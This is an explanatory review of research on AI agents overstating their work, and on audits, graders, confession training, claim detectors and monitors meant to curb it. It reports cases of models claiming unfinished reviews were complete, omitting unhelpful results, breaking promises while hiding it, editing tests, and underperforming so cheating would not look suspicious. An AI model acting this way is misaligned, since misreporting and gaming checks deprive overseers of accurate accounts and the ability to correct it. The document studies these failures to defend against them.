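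Many of the tasks required a fixed answer format, such as multiple choice. When Guo and colleagues removed this requirement in a test on three of the models, GLM-4.5's rate of non-disclosure fell from 87.5 to 52.5 per cent, and the other two models also improved. The higher rates therefore partly reflect the format, since a form with no space for "I couldn't open the file" makes an admission harder. Telling agents not to guess and to report problems also helped, but GLM-4.5 still failed to disclose 30 per cent of the time.

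### Research reports that leave out the bad news

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) gives more detail on the Epoch AI experiment mentioned earlier. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU hours to invent a training method. Epoch AI compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's improvement, or 15 per cent after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although its write-up reported a gain. Transcripts show both models recognised that repeating nearly identical training runs would inflate their results. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up did not mention them.

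Owen and Bye conclude that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue" but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored higher with a method derived from the human one, which it had probably learned from its training data, but it did not disclose the source either. There are too few submissions to establish a rate, but they show how much work checking can take, since the researchers had to examine every result themselves.

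### Do agents overstate more when the work is harder?

If making a claim takes the same effort however hard the task is, harder tasks should lead to more overstatement. In the earlier model of effort, however, the effort a task requires affects only whether an agent attempts it, not whether an agent that has failed admits it. Harder work would therefore leave more tasks incomplete, but agents would report honestly on the same share of them.

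Stronger models should find the same review easier, and in OverclaimBench they left fewer reviews incomplete. Claude Fable 5 left 53 per cent incomplete, compared with 75 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, and GPT-5.6-sol left 59 per cent incomplete, compared with 78 per cent for GPT-5.6-luna. But Smyth and colleagues found that capability had no effect on how often incomplete reviews were misleading in either model family. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it.

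That last result suggests the agents were not considering the risk of getting caught, since a random check is much more likely to expose a large gap than a small one. But none of this is a clean test of the theory, because stronger models differ in more than how easily they read files.

Cheating also seems to be more common on harder tasks. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an independent evaluator, access to their most capable internal models. According to URIBurner's summary of the report, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, at least 16 per cent of successful runs on tasks requiring eight hours or more involved cheating. Agents also overclaimed on tasks where they could not easily improve their results step by step. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents went beyond their tasks, deceived their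 operators or both, according to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*.

The 16 per cent figure covers only successful runs, which can make cheating look more common on hard tasks even when it isn't. Suppose agents succeed by cheating in 4 per cent of runs on every task. If they also succeed honestly in 76 per cent of runs on an easy task, cheating accounts for 5 per cent of their successes. If they succeed honestly in only 21 per cent of runs on a hard task, it accounts for 16 per cent.

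*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) avoids this problem by counting attempts. Gui gave models programming problems in an environment where the answer could not leak, and nearly every model still tried to find it. These attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems. This is better evidence that difficulty encourages shortcuts, but an agent that cheats might still report the cheating honestly.

Cheating rates also depend on the model and the test. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same agent software, but believes the prompts can influence such rates. Newer models may cheat less. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

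### How much weight can OverclaimBench bear?

A good reviewer may find more serious flaws by searching a large program for known risks than by reading every file from start to finish. OverclaimBench allows for this, because an agent that reads selectively can still get an admission verdict by disclosing it. In one run, the judge gave this verdict to Claude Opus 5, which reported that it had read about 100 files in full and covered the other 120 or so with targeted searches.

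Omissions are easier to dispute than overclaims, since a brief may describe a selective review without listing the files the agent skipped. Counting only overclaims lowers the rate from 80.4 to 52.8 per cent. It also changes the comparison between models, because Grok-4.6 drops from 75.6 to 9.8 per cent while Claude Opus 5 stays at 59.0.

The choice of scenarios limits the results more seriously. Smyth and colleagues developed them mainly by testing versions on Claude Opus, and they used large sets of connected files partly because simpler ones did not reliably elicit overclaiming. This suggests that overclaiming is less common on easier reviews, but it also means the published rates do not represent typical work. Testing on Claude Opus could have biased the results against Claude models, although Claude Opus 5 had the lowest misleading rate. Running each scenario 20 times makes its results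 more precise, but there are still only five scenarios.

Outside researchers cannot freely repeat the test. Smyth and colleagues are withholding the files and code from the public so that future models cannot learn the planted defects in training, but they plan to give vetted researchers access.

Models may also suspect that they are being tested. Smyth and colleagues used neutral prompts to reduce this risk, and argue that their rates are a lower bound if models overclaim more when they believe nobody is watching. The rates could instead be too high if models take less care over tasks they recognise as artificial. Real sessions largely avoid this problem, but they rarely include a list of the files the user wanted the agent to read, which makes claims of complete coverage harder to check.

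## Does changing the grader or the chance of a check change what AI models report?

The Danish taxpayers who received letters responded to audits before they happened. An AI model can respond to a check in advance only if it has learned to use information about checks. Checks during training, however, can also affect a model that has no information about them.

Suppose the developer of the agent in the file review checked 30 per cent of reports during training. With the earlier payoffs (V = 1, h = 0.4, L = 2 and perfect checks), any checking rate above 20 per cent favours admissions, so the model should learn to admit incomplete reviews. A company that then uses the model without checking anything may still receive honest briefs, because everyday use does not update the model. If the developer had checked only 5 per cent of reports, training would have favoured false claims. The company could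 catch those claims by checking every brief, but its checks would not make later briefs more reliable.

Checks after release can change a model's behaviour in only two ways. The developer can train the model on the results, or the model can read about the checks in its instructions and adjust its report. Most experiments on AI models test the second way because it requires no training.

### Rare checks make training noisier

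A developer that cannot check every report can give each check more weight. If it checks a share p of reports, it divides each checked score by p and gives unchecked reports a score of zero. Suppose that, with full checking, a false claim would score −2, an admission 0.4 and a real success 1. At an audit rate of 10 per cent, a checked false claim scores −20, so false claims still average 0.1 × (−20) = −2. Every kind of report keeps its average score at any audit rate above zero, so admitting a failure still scores higher on average than falsely claiming success.

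Individual scores become erratic, however. If a report would score x with full checking, its standard deviation under sparse checking is

|x| × √((1 − p)/p).

The table applies this to false claims. The last two columns show how many reports and checks the developer needs to estimate the average score of these claims with a standard error of 0.5.

| Audit rate | Score of a checked false claim | Standard deviation | Reports needed | Checks needed |
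|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −4 | 2.0 | 16 | 8 |
| 10% | −20 | 6.0 | 144 | 14 |
| 1% | −200 | 19.9 | 1,584 | 16 |

At low audit rates, precision depends almost entirely on the number of checks, so fifteen checks give about the same precision whether they are spread over 150 reports or 1,500. But training updates the model after each batch, and at an audit rate of 1 per cent, only one or two reports in a batch of 150 are checked.

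Limiting extreme scores reduces the noise but distorts the averages. Suppose the developer checks 1 per cent of reports and limits all scores to between −20 and 20. A checked success should score 100 and a checked admission 40, but both now score 20, so the model gains nothing by doing the work instead of admitting failure.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues measured this kind of noise in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). In their system, six agents each propose an answer and state how confident they are that it is relevant. A coordinator selects two proposals, and random audits determine part of each agent's payment. When the researchers replayed recorded web-search and database-repair tasks with an audit rate of 10 per cent, the variance of the payments was 15.4 times the full-audit level on the search tasks and 30.1 times on the database tasks.

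Dividing by 0.1 might seem to imply a tenfold increase. The variance can grow by more because a payment that would be positive with full auditing falls to zero whenever there is no audit. If m is the average payment under full auditing and v its variance, and the whole payment depends on an audit, the variance grows by a factor of

10 + 9m²/v.

There were also no audits in 53.7 per cent of rounds on the search tasks and 52.9 per cent on the database tasks. This is close to the 53.1 per cent (0.9⁶) expected if each round has six independent 10 per cent chances of an audit. The replay used a program to choose the best reports and did not train a model, so it measured the noise in the payments but not its effect on learning.

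Dividing by the audit rate also helps when a developer checks bold claims more often than modest ones, because each check of a bold claim then counts for less. It cannot correct for reports the developer never checks, which is another reason to check some reports at random.

### When evaluators accept convincing mistakes

Extra weight compensates for rare checks but not for checks that miss false claims. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) trained language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback on reading-comprehension questions and programming problems, then gave people only three to ten minutes to judge each answer. The training did not make the models better at either task, but people accepted wrong answers more often after it, by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems.

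Although the researchers had not asked for misleading answers, the trained models invented or selected evidence for wrong answers and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried. This fits the theory of deceptive inflation, in which training increases both apparent success and the evaluator's overestimate. However, the experiment compared models before and after training and didn't vary the quality of the evaluators, so it doesn't show how much a more careful evaluator would have reduced the problem.

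OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by o3, a reasoning model it released in April 2025. *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) says that such models may learn to lie about completing a task, or to sound too certain, because this earns high reward in training. To test o3, OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts, and the model usually still answered confidently. OpenAI also estimated that 4.8 per cent of o3's responses in typical ChatGPT conversations were deceptive, compared with 2.1 per cent for GPT-5's reasoning model. OpenAI had trained the newer model to admit when it could not complete a task, but the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot show how much of the fall came from that training.

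### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, ran a more controlled test on early versions of o3. They changed what the models believed about the grader, but not the grader itself. A "belief" here is information that a model has absorbed and can act on. They used *checkpoints*, which are copies saved partway through training, from a run designed only to improve capability, with no safety training.

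The researchers made two copies of each checkpoint and trained them further on invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing tasks no matter what and an OpenAI leadership that demands honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these two preferences. Neither set described how AI models behaved, so the copies had no example to imitate.

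The documents had to describe both preferences because, in preliminary trials with documents about only one authority, models often inferred that other authorities wanted the same thing, and the researchers could not tell which one a model was following. When the leadership and the grader disagree about honesty, a model should be more honest if the one it follows favours honesty.

Each copy then worked on a programming task that it could complete only with a restricted file-editing tool. A supervisor would grant the necessary rights only if the copy promised never to use the tool, so it could complete the task only by breaking its promise. The table shows how often each copy did so in about 300 runs.

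| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's behaviour depended far more on what it had learned about the grader than the early checkpoint's did. The copy that learned that the grader rewards honesty broke its promise much less often than before, at 9 per cent. The other copy broke it 87 per cent of the time, about as often as the late checkpoint did before reading any documents. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents greatly reduced promise-breaking. Højmark and colleagues suspect that this is because all the documents discuss honesty and promises.

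In one transcript that the researchers selected, the late checkpoint recalled the leadership's rule against breaking commitments. It then reasoned that an honest answer would fail the grader's tests and described its plan as "explicit deception". It made the promise, used the tool and did not tell the user.

Another test came closer to measuring overstated results than the one on broken promises. The models had to file regulatory reports when accurate figures would have bad consequences. The models' beliefs about the grader again had a large effect on how often the late checkpoint falsified the report, but only a small effect on the early checkpoint.

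The late checkpoint might have been better at learning from documents of any kind. To test this, the researchers used harmless coding habits, such as using single or double quotation marks. They set four authorities against one another in pairs: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law. Across 14 tests, later checkpoints followed the grader more on average, while results for pairs without the grader changed much less. The increase was clear in two of the four main tests, and results were mixed in the other two.

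Training that rewarded cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research had trained two models on programming tasks in which any solution that passed the tests earned reward, and both models learned to edit the tests. Højmark and colleagues then measured how much beliefs about the grader changed one coding habit on short Python problems. The average shift rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that had learned to cheat, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something broader than how to edit them.

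The o3 results come from a single training run, and each figure comes from one round of further training. In five repeats of a different setting, the rates varied by 4 to 6 points. That much variation could matter for the early checkpoint's 16-point difference, but it cannot explain a 78-point difference. The further training may also have changed the models in ways the researchers did not intend.

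A model like the late checkpoint might report honestly only when it expects a grader to reward honesty. Expecting a check can also lead a model to hide its cheating better. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers. It then submitted a less accurate solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

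### Do models respond to stated payoffs?

A company that uses someone else's model usually cannot retrain it, but it can describe its checks in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested how five commercial models, three from the Qwen family and two from DeepSeek, respond to such descriptions. As before, each model had to rate how much different parts of the input had influenced its answer. Targeted audits, which check parts in proportion to their ratings, give a model an incentive to rate everything at zero, while random audits give it an incentive to rate truthfully.

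The models chose from a menu of ready-made reports. One was truthful, one rated everything at zero, one inflated every rating, and others fell in between. When the menu showed the expected score for each report, the models nearly always chose the all-zero report under targeted audits and the truthful report under random audits. When the prompt described only the audit rule, their choices depended much less on the rule, and they chose the truthful report far less often.

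The models also played repeated rounds in which they received their scores. Under targeted audits, they rated more of the factors that had influenced their answers zero. The effect was clearer in the two strongest models when the game lasted longer and the feedback showed cumulative scores. Zhang and colleagues treat this as evidence only of the effect's direction. The distortion they studied is also understatement rather than overstatement, and choosing the highest number from a menu is easy.

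Zhou and colleagues tested for overstatement directly. They kept each agent's proposal and evidence fixed and asked the same language model to restate its confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, under different payoffs. The agents were small Qwen models and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The last column shows the share of eligible agents whose new report crossed the cutoff for selection.

| Payoff described in the prompt | Average change in confidence | Crossed the cutoff |
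|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% |
| Reward for being selected | +0.218 | 95.8% |
| Reward for being selected, plus a score for accuracy | +0.070 | 51.6% |

The accuracy score works like a check because it falls with the square of the difference between the stated confidence and the outcome. Adding it reduced the inflation by about two-thirds, but about half of the eligible agents still crossed the cutoff. Because the difference is squared, small exaggerations lower the score very little. If the accuracy score has a weight of 1, overstating confidence by 0.1 lowers it by only 0.01 on average, so an agent just below the cutoff gains by exaggerating whenever selection is worth more than 0.01.

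In a further experiment, Zhou and colleagues gave the agents a tool that calculated the expected payoff of each possible report but did not recommend one. With a reward for selection and a score for accuracy, 75.3 per cent crossed the cutoff. Only 2.1 and 0.8 per cent did so under two payment rules that cancelled the benefit of selection. Clearer information about payoffs thus led to honest reports only when the agents had nothing to gain by overstating.

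Neither group trained the models on these payoffs, so the models were responding to a description of rewards. A company that tells its agent "we check 20 per cent of briefs" gives it an audit rule but no table of payoffs. That most resembles the condition in which Zhang and colleagues found that models adapted weakly.

### Incentive wording and promised reviews

Two other experiments changed what the prompt said about incentives or review, but they measured the quality of the work rather than the honesty of the reports. Su ran 240 trials with two models on 60 personal-assistant tasks with verifiable outcomes. Incentive wording in the prompt had no detectable effect on the success rate (p = 0.62). A policy that changed the resources available to the agent raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60 to 100 per cent, at 4.8 times the cost.

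Su argues that an incentive has no effect unless the agent's decisions depend on it. The experiment is consistent with this, but it does not rule out a modest effect of wording. For example, if the true success rates were about 75 and 85 per cent, a simple comparison of two groups of 120 runs would miss the difference about half the time. The gain from extra resources also doesn't show that the resources motivated the agent, since more computation can help an agent that ignores incentives.

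Du (2026), in *Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?*, investigated complaints on social media that Claude models were sabotaging machine-learning work. The study kept the model and the tasks the same and varied what the prompt said about the code. Zafar (2026), in *Don't ask your coding agent if it worked*, describes the updated version, which covers 855 sessions and four prompts:

- The plain task.
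- The task, with a statement that the code would become training data for a new model.
- The same statement, with a warning that no human would review the code.
- The same statement, with a promise that a staff engineer would review every line and sign off by name.

In one task, the agent had to write faster code for a graphics processor. With a 60-minute limit, about nine in ten programs passed under every prompt. The unreviewed sessions ran 25 per cent longer than the plain ones and took 22 per cent more turns, so the agent did not seem to work less when it expected no review. Sessions with a promised review were slightly shorter than the plain ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the other task, the agent repaired a planted bug in all 162 sessions.

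The larger run was inconclusive about whether the warning harmed the work. In an earlier run with a 20-minute limit, the pass rate was 25 per cent lower with the warning than with the plain prompt, but the limit affected some prompts more than others, and the gap shrank in the larger run. Du suggests the agent may have spent the extra time checking its work, but leaves the cause open. Pass rates were so high that promising a review could hardly have improved them.

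Zafar points out that the scoring ignored everything the agent said about its work, so we can't tell from a pass whether the agent's summary was accurate. Researchers could use the same design to study honesty by comparing each final summary with the session's records, preferably on tasks that agents often fail.

Another weakness of experiments that describe checks in a prompt is that models may realise they are being tested. Højmark and colleagues found transcripts in which models recognised a stated conflict between users and a grader as a test, then chose the answer they thought the evaluators wanted. This was one reason the researchers put the information in training documents instead. An agent that becomes more honest after reading about a check may be responding to signs of a test rather than to the stated audit rate.

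### What would more checks do under each explanation?

How checks affect overstatement depends on why the model overstates. If false claims earned reward in training, the model may have learned to claim success out of habit, or it may have learned to do whatever it believes a grader will reward. Changing what the model believes about its grader should change its reports only in the second case.

In the rival account from Smyth and colleagues, training never rewarded a false claim, because the model always did the work it reported. Højmark and colleagues mention a well-known case of this kind of failure, in which a game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. The agent learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin. In Smyth and colleagues' account, claims of success and finished work would likewise have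 always occurred together in training.

Finally, the agent may lose track of which files it opened. The table shows what each explanation predicts, assuming any checks in training are frequent and sensitive enough to keep false claims from raising the agent's expected reward.

| Why the model overstates | More checks on the same training tasks | Checks on harder training tasks | Announcing checks after release |
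|---|---|---|---|
| False claims earned reward and became a habit | Fewer false claims | Fewer false claims | Little effect |
| False claims earned reward, and the model does what it believes a grader wants | Fewer false claims where it expects a grader | Fewer false claims where it expects a grader | Fewer false claims if it believes the announcement |
| Claims and finished work always coincided in training | No effect, because every claim is true | Fewer false claims | Little effect |
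| The model loses track of its work | Fewer errors if it learns to consult its records | Fewer errors if it learns to consult its records | Little effect, unless it prompts the model to consult its records |

Plain error probably explains some false reports, but not all. Confused agents should sometimes understate their success, but most of the false claims that Yang and colleagues classified overstated it. The true share of overstatements may be lower, because users are more likely to challenge a claim when something doesn't work. The Epoch AI transcripts are stronger evidence, because both models identified the problem that their write-ups played down or left out.

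The late o3 checkpoint clearly took its beliefs about the grader into account. It is less clear that the agents in OverclaimBench considered the risk of a check, since how much they left unread hardly affected how often they claimed a complete review. This looks more like a habit or a wrongly generalised goal than a response to risk, but an agent that expected nobody to look at its tool records would behave the same way.

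If a model adjusts its reports to what it believes about the grader, checks in training may teach it when to be honest instead of making it honest everywhere. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which training against deceptive behaviour carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders. Choosing which reports to check at random, after the model has submitted them, prevents it from telling which training reports will be checked, but the model could still notice that training has ended.

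The experiment by Wen and colleagues and OpenAI's account of o3 both support the view that training can reward overstatement. A wrongly generalised goal could still be the cause in other models, whose training tasks may have been easier or better checked. Developers could check this without new training by comparing a random sample of high-scoring reports from past training runs with the records of those runs. Any false reports in the sample would show that training rewarded overstatement. If a large sample contained none, a wrongly generalised goal would be the more likely explanation.

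## What reduces overstatement by AI agents, and what does it cost?

An agent that has failed gains by claiming success when ps is below (V − h)/(V + L). Besides increasing the penalty L, developers can reward admissions of failure more (raise h), make checks easy enough to run on every report (raise p), or make checks better at exposing false claims (raise s). They can also reward the result instead of the report.

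### Rewarding admissions on impossible tasks

According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI trained GPT-5's reasoning model on tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting this. Some coding tasks needed network access or hardware that the model didn't have. In other tasks, OpenAI disabled the web-browsing tool or removed an image the user had asked about.

Checking also takes almost no effort when the task is impossible. The developer created the obstacle, so it knows without reading any records that a claim of success is false. The table shows the share of responses that OpenAI classed as deceptive.

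| Test | o3 | GPT-5 reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

These tests closely resemble the training tasks. The improvement was smaller on a public benchmark of questions that a model should decline to answer, where GPT-5 declined 53 per cent and o3 declined 44 per cent.

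Rewarding every admission of failure can discourage effort, as in the earlier example where an agent stopped attempting even easy tasks. Including impossible tasks, and rewarding admissions only on those, can avoid this problem. Suppose success earns 1, an admission earns 1 on an impossible task and nothing on a feasible one, and there is no penalty. Suppose also that the agent can't tell the two kinds of task apart and fails 20 per cent of the feasible ones.

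| Share of tasks that are impossible | Chance that a failed task was impossible | Exposure needed on feasible tasks to favour admissions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 5% | 21% | 74% |
| 10% | 36% | 44% |
| 20% | 56% | None |

Once more than a sixth of the tasks are impossible, an agent that fails a task does better by admitting failure, even if nobody checks the feasible tasks. The agent still has reason to try. When 20 per cent of tasks are impossible, it earns 0.84 on average if it attempts every task and admits its failures, compared with 0.20 if it gives up immediately. The drawback is that the developer uses a fifth of its training runs on tasks that no agent can complete.

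The method stops working if the agent can recognise the impossible tasks. A broken tool usually returns an error message, so a model might learn to report errors but still overclaim when it has stopped reading early.

### Do later models show that this training failed?

Smyth and colleagues tested three GPT-5.6 models and found that 205 of the models' 219 incomplete reviews (93.6 per cent) were misleading. This result does not measure the effect of rewarding admissions, because the researchers had no version of GPT-5.6 trained without such rewards for comparison. OpenAI may also have changed its training since GPT-5, and the tasks were different, since every OverclaimBench review was feasible.

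The result does show that whatever training these models received did not make them reliably disclose unread files. A developer could isolate the effect of the rewards by training two copies of a model, rewarding admissions in only one, and giving both the same files to review.

### A second report scored only for honesty

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a *confession*, a report that the model writes after its main answer. In it, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated therefore keeps any reward it gained by cheating and gets more if it confesses.

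This amounts to setting h equal to V for the confession in the deterrence condition, because an honest account of failure can score as well as an honest account of success. The threshold then falls to zero, so any chance of exposure favours honesty. If the judge wrongly rejects 10 per cent of honest confessions, it has to reject more than 10 per cent of false ones for honesty to score higher on average. Doing the task well is still rewarded, because the answer is scored separately.

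*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a programming problem that a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving and a 50 per cent chance of passing by cheating, so cheating earns more reward for the answer on average. But even if a confession that falsely denies cheating also has a 50 per cent chance of fooling its judge, the model should admit to cheating as long as the judge accepts honest confessions more than half the time. The judge is likely to do so, because the model can point to exactly where it cheated.

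OpenAI tested the idea with a judge that was bad at counting words. The model had to write sentences of specified lengths, and it learned to add false labels such as "(12)" after them. As training continued, the judge missed more violations in the answers. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet their accuracy rose, eventually reaching nearly 100 per cent.

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke instructions without confessing in an average of 4.4 per cent of cases. OpenAI's wording suggests this is a share of all answers, in which case the share of violations that went unconfessed is higher. If the model broke instructions in a fifth of its answers, for example, it failed to confess 22 per cent of its violations. OpenAI attributes most of these missed confessions to genuine confusion.

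A confession that identifies a specific fault is easy to verify, but verifying one that reports no faults can be as hard as checking the work itself. If the judge can never detect a certain kind of cheating, a model that denies it scores as well as one that admits it. Barak and colleagues add that a model may honestly answer the questions it is asked without revealing problems nobody thought to ask about.

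Confessions also don't prevent false reports. The agent in the file review could still write a false brief, and the company would learn the truth only if it requested and read the confession. The confession would not affect the agent's OverclaimBench score, which is based only on the final reply and the brief. OpenAI describes its work on confessions as a small-scale proof of concept.

### Comparing reports with records

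A company can also check a report against the agent's records, and software can do much of this work. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which gives GPT-6 Astra a coding agent's report and the records of the work that preceded it. The model picks out the claims it can check and looks for misreported observations, evidence from the wrong source or version, overstated success, and faulty technical explanations. It returns a verdict on each claim, with evidence and reasons.

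In a test on 2,356 claims from 409 real reports, FaithDetector caught 87 per cent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 per cent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. GPT-6 Astra, when simply asked to find unfaithful claims, caught 60 per cent of them, and 79 per cent of its flags were correct. In one false alarm, FaithDetector flagged an agent's statement that an installation command had created a certain file, because the agent had not checked afterwards that the file existed. The command normally does create that file.

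At these rates, 1,000 similar reports would contain about 5,760 claims. The table assumes that a person needs three minutes to check each claim and always judges it correctly.

| Result from FaithDetector | Claims | Time to check by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful and flagged | 1,029 | 51 hours |
| Faithful but flagged | 103 | 5 hours |
| Faithful and not flagged | 4,474 | 224 hours |
| Unfaithful but not flagged | 154 | 8 hours |

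Checking only the flagged claims takes about 57 hours instead of 288, which saves 231 hours but misses 154 unfaithful claims. Ignoring the cost of running the detector, the company saves time overall if each missed claim wastes less than 1.5 hours on average. Many would waste less, since half of the disputed claims that Yang and colleagues followed took under six minutes of recorded agent time to resolve, although this excludes the user's time. A false claim about security could do far more harm, so a person should check the most consequential claims whether or not the detector flags them.

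The detector can run on every report, so ps is 0.87, well above the 60 per cent needed in the earlier example when there was no penalty. Losing the reward for exposed claims would therefore be enough to deter false ones, as long as training against the detector did not make it less sensitive.

However, the more claims an honest report makes, the more likely it is to be wrongly flagged. FaithDetector wrongly flags about 2.2 per cent of faithful claims. If these errors are independent, an honest report with two claims has a 4 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, and one with six claims has a 13 per cent chance. Penalising an entire report for any flag would therefore encourage agents to claim less. Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding only the absence of false claims encourages agents to leave things out. They suggest testing a scoring system on overstated, faithful and overcautious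 reports of the same work. All three should get the same score for the task but different scores for reporting.

The accuracy figures rely on the researchers' own labels, which could contain the same mistakes the detector makes. The test also used sessions from public software projects whose developers had chosen to log their work. Companies with poorer records will probably have more claims that nobody can confirm or refute.

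### Finding the evidence for a claim

A reviewer who follows up a flagged claim may have to search hundreds of actions for the relevant evidence. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a tool that organises an agent's records around claims. The tool copies the agent's messages, commands and results, then uses a language model to group them and add links such as "produces", "checked by" and "supports". A reviewer can start from a claim and follow the links back to the original records.

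In one case study, an agent added a function to the software library NetworkX and reported a passing test run in its final message. From the links, the reviewer could see that an early test covered the function's main behaviour and a later one covered an error that the agent noticed only after the first test passed. In the file review, the claim to have read all 100 files should link to each one, and the 40 unread files would have no link.

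Kim and colleagues presented two case studies and did not measure whether the tool saves time. The language model can also group records wrongly or add a false link, so the reviewer still needs access to the originals.

A shorter record can make automated checks take less computation too. In one test in *Write Once, Check Many* (2026), a model read about 2,100 tokens (pieces of text) per check when it had a prepared summary of the agent's run, and 31,200 when it also had the full log. The summary alone gave slightly better results in that test, but adding the log helped in another. Summaries can also omit important details. The best kind tested kept 78 per cent of identifiers, such as the names that show which item an action affected.

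### Proofs that a computer can check

Checking a mathematical proof can take almost no effort. If an agent writes its proof in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, a program verifies every step. The program rejects a proof with a missing step, however confident the agent's summary is, and the reader doesn't have to follow the argument. This saves a lot of reading. One chapter in *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), for example, took about 240 lines of ordinary mathematics and 650 lines of Lean.

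What remains to be checked is whether the formal statement says what was meant. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of a theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. For sets of real numbers, "compact" means closed and bounded. The intended statement is that some point x in the set has a value at least as high as every other point:

there is an x such that, for every y, f(y) ≤ f(x).

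Swapping the order gives

for every y, there is an x such that f(y) ≤ f(x).

This is trivially true because x can equal y. Lean would accept a one-line proof, and an agent could report that it had proved the theorem. Another version leaves out the condition that the set contains at least one point, which makes it false. Lean accepts all three as well-formed statements.

The same thing happens in real projects. The system in the tensor network study sometimes produced valid proofs of weaker theorems than intended. Some statements assumed facts the theorem was supposed to establish, and some definitions excluded cases it was supposed to cover.

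A reviewer therefore has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, but not the proof. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) treats this as a separate task, in which a model decides whether a formal statement matches an informal claim. A principal can also write the formal statement before the agent starts, so the agent can't choose an easier one.

Proofs help less when nobody can state the objective formally. A company could ask for a proof that a billing program never charges the same invoice twice, but it would struggle to define a "thorough security review" formally.

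### Grading the result instead of the report

A grader that examines only the result gives the report no weight, so a false claim earns nothing.

Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, asked two open-weight models to improve machine-learning programs. Half of the runs were invalid when the score came from the evaluation program in the agent's own workspace. None were invalid when the score came from a trusted copy outside the workspace, but the median run took about 25 to 31 per cent longer. An agent may also tamper with other evidence, so developers should store records and scoring programs where the agent cannot change them.

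Grading the result works well only if the grader can measure what matters. As *Verify by Doing* (2026) illustrates, checking a spreadsheet's headers doesn't test the relationships between its cells. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and the grader tests 12. An agent that misses three at random has only a 5 per cent chance of passing. But if training teaches the agent which 12 are tested, it can neglect the other eight and always pass.

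A grader can also accurately measure the wrong thing. In one case that Yang and colleagues studied, an agent submitted a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The service was healthy but still running the old version.

The result may also be correct for the wrong reason. *GroundEval* (2026) gives the example of an agent that retrieves a correct fact from another user's data. NIST, the US standards agency, describes models that searched the internet for answers to test questions. Blocking a site that hosted many of the tests reduced their performance by about 15 per cent. To catch this, a grader needs to know how the agent reached its answer as well as whether the answer is right.

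When evidence is missing, a grader should be able to return "unresolved" instead of guessing. Developers can test how the grader handles gaps by hiding parts of the evidence from completed runs. *AgentEval* (2026) did this with 1,152 repeated checks, without rerunning the agents.

A file review leaves the program unchanged, so there is little to grade apart from the brief. The company could plant ten flaws, each in a different file, and reward the agent for each one it finds. An agent that reads 60 files chosen at random would find about six, if it recognised every planted flaw in those files. However, creating realistic flaws takes time, and the agent may learn to look only for the kinds that the company plants.

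### When the checker becomes the new proxy

If a checker's verdict affects the reward, training favours whatever gets past the checker. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems with a loophole that let it pass without solving them. They penalised the model whenever a monitor detected cheating. The monitors included a language model that read the answers and a *probe*, which measures signs of cheating in Qwen's internal activity. Most runs still ended in cheating, although the monitors had been accurate before training.

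Simulated monitors that made mistakes at random did as well or better, even when they were less accurate. With a random monitor that was right 90 per cent of the time, the average reward was about 0.8 for cheating and about 1.25 for an honest attempt. Because the monitor's mistakes followed no pattern, the model could not find a kind of cheating that usually escaped detection. A real monitor tends to repeat the same mistakes, so its accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it will work during training.

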